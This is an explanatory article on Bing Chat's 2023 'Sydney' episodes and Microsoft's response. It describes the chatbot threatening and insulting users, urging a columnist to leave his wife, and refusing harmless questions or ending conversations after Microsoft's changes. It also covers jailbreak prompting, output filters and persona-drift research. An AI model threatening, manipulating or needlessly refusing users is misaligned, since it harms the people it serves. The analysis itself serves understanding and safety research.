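| Who was chatting | What the chatbot wrote | Was it provoked? | Length before the tone changed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Hagen | Ranked its rules above his safety; threatened to report him | Yes, by a leading question | 1 message | Willison |
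| yaosio | Despair over its lost memory | By accident | 3 messages | Willison |
| Edwards, Ars Technica | Denied the leak; attacked the site | Mildly, with a critical article | Its first response to the article | Tech Newsday |
| O'Brien | Hitler comparison; murder claim | Partly, by questions about its errors | A handful of questions to turn defensive; the worst came later | NBC DFW |
| Thompson | Revenge on von Hagen | Yes, he told it to ignore its rules | 6 messages | Stratechery |
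| Curious_Evolver | Insults; demand for an apology | No, beyond correcting an error | About 8 messages | Willison |
| The Verge | Spying on developers | Yes, by a request for gossip | Unclear | *Bing Unbound* |
| Lazar | Death threat | Unclear | Unclear | My Modern Met |
| Roose | Love; told him to leave his wife | The dark fantasies, yes; the love, only indirectly | About an hour | Mind Matters |

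The chatbot could turn hostile even in a short session, as O'Brien reported at the time. In every case with a usable message count, it did so in fewer than 15 messages.

Screenshots can leave out the start of a conversation, so some of these counts may be too low. Von Hagen's count is probably accurate, because the reply that threatened him opens with "Hello, this is Bing," and under the leaked rules Sydney was supposed to introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the beginning of a conversation.

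Once a conversation had gone wrong, continuing it did seem to make it worse. The film quarrel and O'Brien's conversation both got nastier message by message, and the only sustained declarations of love among these cases came in the second hour of a two-hour chat. But this didn't always happen. After the filter deleted the revenge answer, Thompson kept pressing the chatbot over six more messages and got little more than a retort. The material that the user or the search results had put into a conversation seems to have mattered at least as much as its length. There are only nine cases, and people published all of them because they were strange, so they don't support much stronger conclusions.

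### Replies that disappeared

Several replies disappeared after users had seen them, including the paragraphs on revenge shown to Thompson, the passage about a virus and nuclear codes shown to Roose, and one reply to O'Brien. Dazed described another angry reply that vanished after a pause, in an argument with the journalist Harry McCracken about his old high school.

The output filter worked, but Bing displayed each reply while the model was still writing it, so users could read text before the filter removed it. In one of Thompson's sessions, the chatbot had written about 50 lines of dialogue between Sydney and Venom before the filter removed them, which left time to read most of the exchange. Thompson had started recording his screen by then, so he kept a copy.

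The filter removed a hypothetical revenge plan that Thompson had requested, but it left the threat to von Hagen and the comparison of O'Brien to Hitler up long enough for screenshots. It might have been looking for detailed descriptions of harm, which an insult or a threat to call the police doesn't contain.

It's also unclear whether deleting a reply from the screen removed it from the text that the model received at the next turn. When Thompson asked for the erased answer, the chatbot said it had been inappropriate and hypothetical. This may mean the answer was still in the model's input, but the chatbot could have inferred as much from Thompson's own messages, which mentioned the erasure and asked it to pretend. If the deleted text did stay in the input, the filter was hiding hostile replies from users while still letting them influence the next reply.

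People rarely captured screenshots of replies that the filter deleted within seconds, so the public collection consists mainly of replies the filter let through.

### Volunteers, screenshots and no denominator

These people were curious students, Reddit users and journalists whom nobody had assigned to test Bing Chat, and many of them were enjoying themselves. Willison wrote that he had been laughing out loud at the examples all day. Thompson wanted a company to sell Sydney without the restrictions. They quickly showed that the failure existed. The hostility was public no later than six days after the launch, and within two more days several people had reproduced some version of it.

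Published conversations were a poor guide to how common the failure was, because people were more likely to post a conversation in which Bing called them a bad user than an ordinary one. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president, told Allyn that the cases were "literally a handful of examples" among what was by then a million testers. The million is the closest available figure for total use, but dividing the handful by it doesn't give a failure rate. The handful were published conversations, mostly from the first ten days, while the million were people, including those whom Microsoft admitted later. If each tester had one conversation and one in a thousand went badly, there would be a thousand bad conversations, and newspapers might still have printed only a handful. In the same report, Allyn said that he and many other testers had had strange experiences.

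The cases also weren't independent. Roose and Thompson went looking for Sydney after seeing screenshots, and they knew roughly what to try. The chatbot's searches also brought earlier stories into later conversations. The chatbot attacked Edwards over his coverage, and Thompson started with questions about von Hagen. These reports are weaker evidence than the same number from people who had never heard of the problem, which is another reason to value the argument about *Avatar*.

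Some of the evidence also has to be taken on trust. Only Thompson saw the first reply he lost, and a screenshot can be faked in a few minutes. The critics also made honest mistakes. Willison's post repeated a claim that Bing had invented a cord for a cordless vacuum cleaner in Microsoft's launch demonstration. A version with a cord did exist, and he later added an apology to Bing. The general finding still holds, because Hutchins and Ars Technica reproduced the hostility themselves. Measuring how often it happened would require Microsoft's logs.

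## Microsoft's response, 15 February to June 2023

Microsoft first commented at length on 15 February, the day before Roose's column, in a mostly positive post about the preview's first week. It wrote that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. It did not report how many people had rated answers or give a separate figure for long chats, so the approval may have come mostly from people who asked ordinary questions, such as ones about televisions. Microsoft was also pleased that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", a use it said it hadn't fully envisioned.

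Microsoft had found that in sessions of "15 or more questions", Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't match its "designed tone". The company said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. To reduce the confusion, Microsoft thought it might add a tool for clearing the conversation and starting again. To address the copied tone, it was looking at ways to give users finer control.

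Microsoft added that the tone problem took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not run into it. Three days earlier, the Reddit user who asked where *Avatar* was showing had encountered a very similar problem without trying. Microsoft's post did not mention the chatbot's threats.

### The cap of 17 February

Early on 17 February, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported that the company was considering limits. Microsoft imposed them the same day, capping the chat at five turns per session and 50 turns per day and saying that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, Bing told the user to start a new topic, and the user clicked a broom icon to clear the old one. After the fiftieth turn of the day, the chatbot stopped working and asked the user to come back tomorrow, according to *Microsoft limits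 Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic* (Bowden).

The session limit kept the model's input short by limiting the length of each conversation. It did not change the system prompt, the output filter, or the model's *weights*, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine which words the model is likely to write next.

The purpose of the daily limit is less clear, and Microsoft did not give a separate reason for it. A user who clicked the broom after every fifth turn could have ten fresh conversations in a day, and the tenth would contain no more text to confuse the model than the first.

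Microsoft wrote, citing its usage data, that the "vast majority" of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is odd support for a five-turn cap, because a turn contains two messages, so a 50-message chat probably runs to 25 turns. Microsoft did not publish the share of chats that went past five turns, or past the 15 questions at which it had said the problems began.

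Even 1% amounts to a thousand chats in every 100,000. If those chats ran to 25 turns, all of them were well inside the range that Microsoft had just described as risky.

The five-turn cap was a third of the length that Microsoft had associated with the problem, but it would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen, which came in reply to a single message, or the chatbot's despairing replies to yaosio, which took three. The other changes Microsoft made that month did apply to short conversations.

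### Conversations that Bing ended

On 22 February a Bloomberg reporter, Davey Alba, thanked Bing for being so cheerful. It answered politely and suggested some next messages for her, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" She clicked that one, and Bing replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation." When she asked whether she had said something wrong, she got several blank replies.

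Alba also asked whether she could call the chatbot Sydney, just as a pretend name. It wrote that it had nothing to tell her about Sydney, and then, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* (2023) reported that a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had updated the service several times after user feedback, but did not directly address these refusals.

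The chatbot also declined many harmless questions. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* listed "How are you?" and "What is Bing Chat?" among the questions it now refused, along with "Who is Sydney?"

It is unclear which part of the system produced these refusals. Willison (2023), in the 24 February post *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, attributed them to "aggressive filters" that cut off talk about the chatbot's opinions or feelings. Fortune (2023) quoted the same apology that Alba and Tom's Hardware had received, which supports his explanation, because a filter that replaces flagged replies with a prepared message would produce the same wording each time. The blank replies also look like the result of a filter. But the reply about Sydney had its own wording and mentioned the subject by name, so the model may have written it under instruction.

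Microsoft had also revised the system prompt, instructing Sydney to end the conversation when it disagreed with the user and to "refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience". If the model had followed the rule about disagreements during the 12 February argument over *Avatar*, it would have ended the conversation after the first contradiction, which would have spared the user the insults but still not told them where the film was showing.

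These rules affected the model's instructions, and Microsoft disclosed little about them. Microsoft gave one sample line from the metaprompt in its document on responsible AI, an instruction to communicate in the user's language of choice. People seem to have noticed the refusals, because the document's examples of ready-made questions for users include "Why won't Bing respond on some topics?"

### The complaints

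Many users were furious about the cap and called the restricted product useless. Some, who believed Sydney had been sentient, said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Bowden had expected the cap to matter little to most people, since he couldn't imagine anyone using the chatbot more than a few times a week.

Some users missed Sydney's outbursts, which Microsoft had meant to remove. But people who needed a sixth turn to plan a trip, or who asked the chatbot how it was, lost part of the service that Microsoft had advertised ten days before the cap.

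The word "lobotomized" also suggests that Microsoft changed the model itself, but the company had announced no such change. Shorter conversations and a stricter prompt can make the same model seem much duller. Gizmodo asked Microsoft what had happened to Sydney and got no answer. Microsoft had not mentioned the name in its updates on the chatbot's progress.

### Prompt v96 and the conversation styles

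Microsoft began to relax the restrictions within days. Parakhin, the executive who had said that nobody complained about the Indian tests, described the next step on Twitter as "Prompt v96", adding that his team had "iterated on prompts a lot". He said the new version would change the chatbot's tone of voice and lift some constraints, and called it a prerequisite for allowing longer conversations. Willison, who quoted the tweet, took it as confirmation that the prompt controlled a lot of Bing's behavior.

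By the end of February, v96 was running. Parakhin said that Bing would now refuse far fewer requests and invent fewer facts, according to Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’*. Users could also choose between three conversation styles: Precise, Balanced and Creative. Microsoft had suggested a similar switch in its first-week post, to make answers more exact or more inventive.

Gizmodo's reporter tested the three styles by asking each for its opinion on bears. Precise replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. Balanced wrote that bears were fascinating animals, and Creative agreed, then went on to discuss the Chicago Bears football team. When the reporter asked where Sydney had gone, Creative answered that Sydney was not its name and that it had no emotions about losing it. It ended the conversation when he asked whether it was having an existential crisis. So v96 had made the chatbot more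 talkative, but even in Creative it still would not discuss some questions about its inner life.

In release notes from early March, Microsoft wrote that it had improved some behaviors that had "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". This was about as close as the company's updates came to describing the hostility, but "defensive" could refer either to the earlier chatbot, which had insulted users in arguments about what year it was, or to the later version, which said goodbye when a reporter mentioned Sydney. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed.

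The refusals took longer to fix. On 5 April, almost seven weeks after the cap, Parakhin announced Prompt v98. OnMSFT (2023) reported that it would arrive in two stages. The first was meant to reduce how often Bing refused to create something, such as computer code, and the second to reduce "disengagements", Parakhin's term for conversations that the chatbot broke off.

Microsoft did not say what the style switch did inside the system. Since the styles arrived with v96, they probably involved different instructions. They soon differed in other ways too. Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) from mid-March announced a larger *context window* for Creative, which let the model take in more text at once, and a test of a change to Balanced that made replies shorter and much faster. It is unknown whether all three styles used the same weights.

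In February, Microsoft had capped conversations because too much conversation text confused the model. A month later, it was enlarging the model's context window, partly to allow longer conversations.

### How the cap rose

Microsoft first raised the cap on 21 February, four days after imposing it, to six turns per session and 60 per day. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, the company said it intended "to bring back longer chats" and was working on a responsible way to do so. It also promised to raise the daily limit to 100 turns soon. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* noted that ordinary searches would then stop counting towards the total. Both changes came on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*.

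After that, Microsoft's executives usually announced the increases on Twitter. Parakhin confirmed a rise to eight turns per session on 4 March. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) listed the change among the small updates that Microsoft had not promoted in a blog post. Three days later, Parakhin apologized because the limit had accidentally dropped back to six. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) quoted him as saying that things seemed "to be holding up fine".

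Mehdi raised the session limit to ten turns the next day and credited "steady progress with quality of experience". He gave no specifics, as Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) pointed out. On 13 March he announced a limit of 15 turns (Neowin, 2023). Ribas announced the last two increases (OnMSFT, 2023; Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, 2023).

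| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit | gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Windows Central |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Neowin |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
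| 28 March | 20 | 200 | OnMSFT |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

The daily limit counted turns, though press reports sometimes called it a number of chats or sessions, which would have made it far more generous. Windows Central's *Bing Chat gets chattier and expands image creator support in latest update* quoted Microsoft's June release notes, which gave 300 as the "total number of turns per day". That was enough for ten conversations of 30 turns, just as the original 50 had been enough for ten of five turns.

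The June increase also applied to conversations in a user's chat history. Search Engine Land's *Bing Chat increases chat turns, adds visuals to travel queries* reported that people could resume a conversation that had hit the old limit. In February, Microsoft had wanted the context cleared at the end of every session.

By 13 March, users could again have conversations of 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had said a month earlier that problems arose. By June, the limit was twice that. The company published no measurements showing that the chatbot now behaved better at those lengths. Mehdi's "steady progress" may well have rested on solid internal data, but outsiders could not verify the claim.

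In September 2023, Parakhin wrote that "nobody hits 30, like, seriously". Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quoted him as saying that the limit had become more of a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed. On his account, the limit no longer served mainly to keep the model from getting confused.

### Whether Microsoft retrained the model

Microsoft did not disclose any retraining to remove the hostile behavior. Its April document on responsible AI describes safeguards including the waiting list, the sign-in requirement, the grounding of replies in search results, classifiers, the metaprompt and notices that users were talking to an AI. A separate entry covers "conversational drift", Microsoft's name for what happened in very long sessions. The only remedy it gives is the limit on turns, though Microsoft added that it was still evaluating other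 approaches.

Two of Microsoft's remarks might suggest that it also changed the language model itself. Microsoft wrote that it used its red-teamers' findings to expand "the datasets that Bing uses for improving the system". Those could have been training data for the language model, but they could equally have been test questions or examples for the classifiers. In the post of 21 February, the company promised updates as it made "improvements in the model", but it used the word "model" loosely and may not have meant GPT-4 itself.

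The April document also describes how Microsoft measured harmful replies. Staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and an automated agent used them to chat with Bing in the role of a user. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations using guidelines adapted from those of human experts. Staff refined these guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well the system avoided harmful content, and it updated the tests whenever the product changed.

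This method could have shown whether Sydney still appeared after 10 or 20 turns. But Microsoft named measures for harmful content, unsupported statements and *jailbreaks* (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and none for hostility or drift. It gave no results for the measures it did name.

None of this proves that the weights stayed the same. Bing could have moved from its early version of GPT-4 to a later one after the model's public release on 14 March. Microsoft did not mention such a switch in the release notes it published that week, which covered faster replies, the Edge sidebar and group chats in Skype.

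By February 2024, the company had renamed the product Copilot and revised the document, but had left the entry on conversational drift almost unchanged (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft wrote that it had limited the number of turns per session and was continuing "to evaluate additional approaches".

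## Why the chatbot behaved this way

Microsoft suggested in the first week that long conversations turned Bing Chat hostile. If so, limiting the number of turns made sense. People outside the company soon suggested other explanations. Some thought the model had missed a stage of its training. Others blamed the secrets in its system prompt, the news stories about itself that it found through search, or the science fiction in its training text. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but it matters which ones are, because each calls for a different repair. For example, a five-turn limit would not make up for a missing stage of training.

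### Long sessions and copied tone

Parakhin explained the confusion on Twitter in more detail than Microsoft's blog posts did. The model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with tags marking who wrote each part. In long exchanges, he wrote, the model stopped distinguishing the user's messages from its own and continued the pattern, so an argument led to more arguing. Users could cause this deliberately by writing very rude or strange things for several turns, until the model started predicting the user's next message instead of answering the last one. Switching topics also confused the model, he said, because it kept continuing the previous conversation.

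The quarrel over *Avatar* fits this account surprisingly well. The user was right about the year, so the user could reasonably have written "You are wasting my time and yours" or demanded an apology. A model that had mixed up the speakers might well produce what the user would have said.

Parakhin added that most conversations lasted one to three turns and that his team had only recently discovered the drift in long ones. The rarity of long conversations would help explain why Microsoft missed the drift.

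Conversation length can't be the whole cause, because every published case with a usable message count went wrong before the 15-question threshold that Microsoft had named. The chatbot threatened von Hagen in its first reply, when there was no earlier conversation to confuse it, and it correctly distinguished him from itself.

The other half of Microsoft's explanation, that the chatbot copied its users' tone, also doesn't fit some of the best-known cases. Yaosio showed no distress when remarking that a box was empty, and Roose was trying to buy a rake, yet in both conversations the chatbot was far more emotional than the user.

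### How much human feedback the model had received

In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he was surprised by how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be. He also raised the more worrying possibility that Bing might be using a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger models.

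Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, suggested instead in a comment on Hubinger's post that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF. He also suggested that the searches then added unpredictable text to its input.

Branwen's argument is partly about timing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months improving its behavior, partly with human feedback, before releasing it in March 2023. Microsoft had a version by the summer of 2022, so its copy probably predated most of that work. Microsoft could have done its own RLHF, but that requires large numbers of human comparisons and a training process that is notoriously hard to get right. Ordinary fine-tuning needs little more than a set of good examples, and Branwen thought an engineer with a few months to ship a chatbot would choose it instead.

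The rest of the argument is about how Sydney behaved after a mistake. A model that learns only by imitating good conversations gets few examples of what an assistant should do after writing an insulting reply, because those conversations don't contain such replies. If the model does write an insult, it has little training for what comes next, and the next reply may be worse. RLHF scores replies that the model wrote itself, which gives it some practice at avoiding such problems. Branwen observed that ChatGPT tended to return quickly to its normal manner, while Sydney's errors accumulated. Sydney also repeated itself a lot, as models without RLHF often do.

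OpenAI's staff later partly supported this account. Dave Willner, the company's head of trust and safety, told The Atlantic that GPT-4 had "a tendency to be a bit of a mirror" when it first emerged from training. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said it could suggest "crazy, manipulative things" when someone asked how to get a person to date them. Human testers' ratings then steered it towards safer replies. The copied tone that Microsoft observed may therefore have been a tendency of the early model that OpenAI was still training out.

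Branwen's later claim that the hypothesis had been confirmed overstates the evidence. Microsoft confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4, but not that the model lacked RLHF. OpenAI reportedly warned about insufficient training without specifying which training was missing.

The main evidence against Branwen's explanation came in December 2023, in Charles Duhigg's New Yorker article about Microsoft and OpenAI. Duhigg, who drew largely on people at Microsoft, described a test in which a red-team member had GPT-4 play a sexual predator talking to a child. It did so alarmingly well, and Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards. Duhigg names RLHF as one of them. Hundreds of workers compared pairs of replies from Microsoft's version of the model, and the model learned from hundreds of thousands of their choices.

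Branwen said he did not know how to reconcile this with Sydney's behavior, and suggested that Microsoft's staff might have blurred the order of events, or that Microsoft had done the RLHF badly. The article doesn't clearly date the work. A remark by Parakhin on 1 March 2023 is consistent with a late date. When someone on Twitter asked him what the new conversation styles changed inside the system, he listed "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" along with different prompts. According to him, then, some of the models in Bing had gone through RLHF by that date and the styles did not all run on the same weights, but he did not say whether that was new.

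A less dramatic explanation would also reconcile the two accounts. A model could have had a good deal of RLHF and still have become Sydney, depending on what the workers rated. The example in Duhigg's article is how to answer questions about twelve-year-olds and condoms. Workers who rated many replies of that kind would have taught the model to be careful about sex, violence and crime, but very little about losing an argument gracefully unless they had also been given arguments to rate.

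Other people on LessWrong doubted that missing RLHF explained the repetition. One pointed out that some earlier models without RLHF, including Google's LaMDA, had not repeated themselves this way, and suspected poor training data instead. Hubinger's worry also counts against Branwen's explanation. He had co-written a study at the AI developer Anthropic which found that when models answered as an assistant, larger models and those with more RLHF gave answers expressing a stronger wish to avoid being shut down. If that result carried over to Bing, more RLHF would not necessarily have helped. However, OpenAI released the finished GPT-4 to the public a month later, and it did not produce a comparable wave of threats and love letters, so size alone is an unlikely cause.

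The February model had probably received little human feedback about its manner in difficult conversations, and it is still unsettled whether it had received any.

### A secret name and rules to defend

The system prompt gave the chatbot a name to hide and rules to treat as "confidential and permanent". In stories about a character with a secret, someone usually tries to discover it. The prompt may have set up that kind of story, with the curious user as the intruder.

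Von Hagen's case is the best evidence, because the chatbot's threat was explicitly about the rules he had published. In *AI #1*, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote that this case could be said to have started it all. The prompt's wording also appeared in ordinary refusals. One LessWrong user noticed that the chatbot called its instructions "permanent" when declining to reveal them, although their permanence was irrelevant to the question.

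Another user suggested that Microsoft had deliberately trained Sydney to be somewhat aggressive towards people who tried to extract its instructions, and that the aggression had spread to other situations. Branwen replied that nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained Sydney, and the suggestion remains unconfirmed for that reason.

The published prompt may also be incomplete. Microsoft had confirmed it to The Verge, but Parakhin disputed that it was the real one, saying the real prompt would contain *few-shots*, sample exchanges for the model to imitate. Both statements could be true if users had extracted the rules without the samples. One LessWrong user later reported recovering a sample conversation with someone called "Human A". Any missing samples would matter because a model may pick up its manner more readily from a sample conversation than from a rule.

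But the prompt was present in every conversation, and most of them were polite. It can explain what Sydney was defensive about when users asked about its rules, but it does little to explain an argument about cinema listings.

### Reading about itself

Bing Chat could find articles about itself within hours of publication, which ChatGPT could not do at that time. Branwen thought it was the first public case of a powerful language model connected to a search engine that indexed social media so quickly. He predicted a loop in which users would post Sydney's strangest replies, other users would ask Sydney about itself, and the search would add those replies to the model's input as a description of Sydney.

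Several of the hostile conversations, including those of von Hagen, Edwards and O'Brien, involved this kind of material. Branwen also warned that Bing had begun retrieving the LessWrong comments about Sydney, so anyone testing it after 16 February was partly testing what people had written about it. That makes later examples, such as the threat to Lazar, harder to interpret.

Gupta reported the hostility from India in November 2022, when a search would have found practically no coverage of Sydney. This is strong evidence that such coverage was not the original cause. Searches also usually turned Thompson's Sydney back into Bing, so their effect evidently depended on the results.

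### A familiar story

Sydney's replies followed recognizable plots, such as stories about machines that long to be free, fall in love or lose their memory. Language models are trained on many such stories. When a user asks a chatbot about its hidden self, the conversation starts to resemble the opening of one, and the model continues it.

This explanation accounts for the content of the replies better than the others do. Confusion about who said what might make a chatbot incoherent or rude, but there is no obvious reason it would lead a chatbot to propose to a columnist. The explanation also fits yaosio's case, which involved no secret, no news story and no angry user. Yaosio had asked about a forgotten conversation, and the chatbot responded with the grief that usually appears in such a scene.

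ChatGPT's training data presumably included the same stories, so they alone can't explain why Bing's model imitated them so easily. Weaker training is the obvious candidate for the other cause.

### Which cases each explanation fits

The table compares each explanation with the cases, based on the published excerpts. It omits the amount of RLHF because that would have been the same in all the February conversations. Weak training would have made the behavior easier to trigger but would not have determined what triggered it.

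| Case | Long session | Copied tone | Rules to defend | News about itself | Familiar story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta, November 2022 | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| von Hagen | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| yaosio | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Edwards, Ars Technica | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The quarrel over *Avatar* | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| O'Brien | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
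| Thompson, revenge plan | No | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Roose | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Conversation length is clearly needed to explain the chatbot's behavior only in Roose's case. The conversations that went bad within a few messages mostly involved the chatbot's rules or news about it, and either could enter a conversation at the first turn.

The last column has no "No" entries, but this is weaker evidence for its explanation than it looks. Almost any reply resembles some story, so it's hard to imagine a conversation that would have counted against it. The quarrel over *Avatar* remains the hardest case because none of the explanations fits it well. The mix-up of speakers that Parakhin described is perhaps the best available guess, even though the conversation was short.

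### Later experiments on persona drift

Researchers have since studied how other models leave their assistant character during a conversation, which they call *persona drift*. The most detailed study, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), examined three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta.

The researchers worked with *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Unlike the weights, these change with every input. The researchers listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model checked whether the answers were in character, and the researchers dropped the ones that weren't. They then averaged the activations over the remaining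 answers to get a *role vector*, a long list of numbers that represents the model playing that role.

They did the same with the model answering as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

*v* = *a* − *r*

Here *a* is the average activation when the model answers as its normal assistant self, and *r* is the average of the vectors for roles it played fully. The researchers measure how assistant-like the model is at any moment by how far its activations extend in the direction of the result, *v*. The consultant and reviewer roles score high, while the ghost, bard and leviathan roles score low.

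The axis also affects behavior. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be the characters in their prompts and gave themselves birthplaces and years of experience. Pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The tests for drift used other AI models to play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. All three models tested stayed close to their normal character when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The messages that moved them furthest asked a model to reflect on its own workings or say what its existence felt like, disclosed emotional distress, or requested a particular literary voice.

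Roose's questions about a shadow self clearly belong in that group. In one case study that resembles his conversation, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, which was cautious at first but eventually told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." But the request about *Avatar* is the sort of practical question that kept these models steady, so the experiments don't help explain that case.

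Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position depended on the user's latest message or on its own earlier positions. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The researchers concluded that the latest message matters most, which fits von Hagen's single message better than Microsoft's emphasis on long sessions. The two influences can't be fully separated, however, because what a user writes at turn 12 depends on the previous 11 turns.

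In another case study, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal stock tips. Practical questions gradually brought it out of the role, until it refused a request for a fake passport in half of the reruns. Roose's question about a rake worked less well on Sydney. Bing's model may have been harder to bring out of character than Qwen, or one practical question may not have been enough.

Drifting from the assistant persona made it easier for a model to take on other characters, and its behavior then depended on which character the conversation suggested. Drifting did not make a model hostile by itself, and distance from the assistant was only moderately correlated with harmful answers. Qwen was about as far from the assistant when playing an angel as when playing a demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

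The method builds on *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025), which found similar directions for single traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Measuring these traits let the researchers detect when fine-tuning had changed a model's character. Someone with access to Sydney's model could use the same measurements to help test the claim that hasty fine-tuning produced the persona.

The model's size may also have contributed. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, had pairs of AI agents discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists use to study how strangers become close. Across nine models, the larger ones drifted more, and giving them a persona did not reliably reduce the drift. This lends some support to Hubinger's worry about larger models. But the largest size group contained only one model, and the study measured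 changes in style and in answers to personality questionnaires, which are very different from threats.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to hold models in place, with a method they call *activation capping*. It is unrelated to Microsoft's turn cap, because it lets the conversation continue and changes the model's activations while it writes. At certain layers of the model, the method replaces the activation *h* as follows:

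new *h* = *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position on the axis, with *v* scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5. The model can still vary in every other direction.

The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit harmful answers. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such prompts had worked at least 65% of the time on the models studied, so more than a quarter would still work after the cut. The researchers also replayed several of the conversations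 that had drifted. With capping, Llama no longer endorsed the simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, and it suggested contact with other people.

This comes much closer to correcting a failure than ending the conversation does, since the user can keep talking. But the researchers didn't test it on insults or on arguments about dates. They simulated the users, and none of their models was among the most capable of its time.

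### When a long conversation makes a model milder

Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found that models that started out unpleasant became less so as a conversation went on. If length itself produced hostility, the models should have become more hostile. The researchers instructed three models to be cynical and sarcastic while still helping, and ran each through 100 conversations of 100 turns. A judge model, which they had calibrated against human ratings, scored every reply on seven-point scales.

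In the first third of the conversations, the instruction raised the score for inappropriate communication well above each model's normal level. The effect then wore off in two of the three models.

| Model | Early rise above the model's normal score | Change over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +3.37 | −2.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.50 | −3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.55 | −0.15 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini were nearly as polite as usual by the end, while Gemini stayed sarcastic almost throughout. Reani and colleagues also tried a cold, impersonal persona, and all three models became warmer than their instructions allowed.

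One possible reason is that a model pays less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues, whose work Lu's team cites, had already found that this makes personas set in a system prompt fade within a few turns. The model then falls back on whatever character its training made the default, which for GPT-4o-mini was a courteous assistant. If Branwen is right, Bing's model may not have had such a settled default, and the conversation itself would have had more influence on the character that emerged.

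The experiment was a milder test than a real quarrel. The users' messages came from fixed scripts, so a simulated user never reacted to a sarcastic reply, and the two sides could not provoke each other into escalating. The software also dropped older parts of the conversation, so the models may never have had all 100 turns in their input. Still, the study shows that many turns alone are not enough to make a chatbot hostile. Curious_Evolver's conversation was much shorter, but each message in it contradicted the one before.

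### What only Microsoft could test

All of these experiments used other models, most of them released more than a year after Sydney. They show that models can drift and what tends to cause it. This makes some explanations of Sydney more plausible, but it can't establish which one is true. Computing an Assistant Axis requires a model's activations. Microsoft has never released the weights of the February 2023 model, and no outsider has reported examining them.

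The tests would be fairly simple for anyone with the model's weights. They could rerun the quarrel over *Avatar* with clearer tags for the two speakers to test Parakhin's explanation, or remove the secret name from the system prompt and ask von Hagen's question again. They could also compare the model with OpenAI's finished GPT-4 on the same conversations to see how much difference the later training made. Microsoft may have run some of these tests in 2023, but it has published no results.

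## Where the behaviour returned, 2023 to 2026

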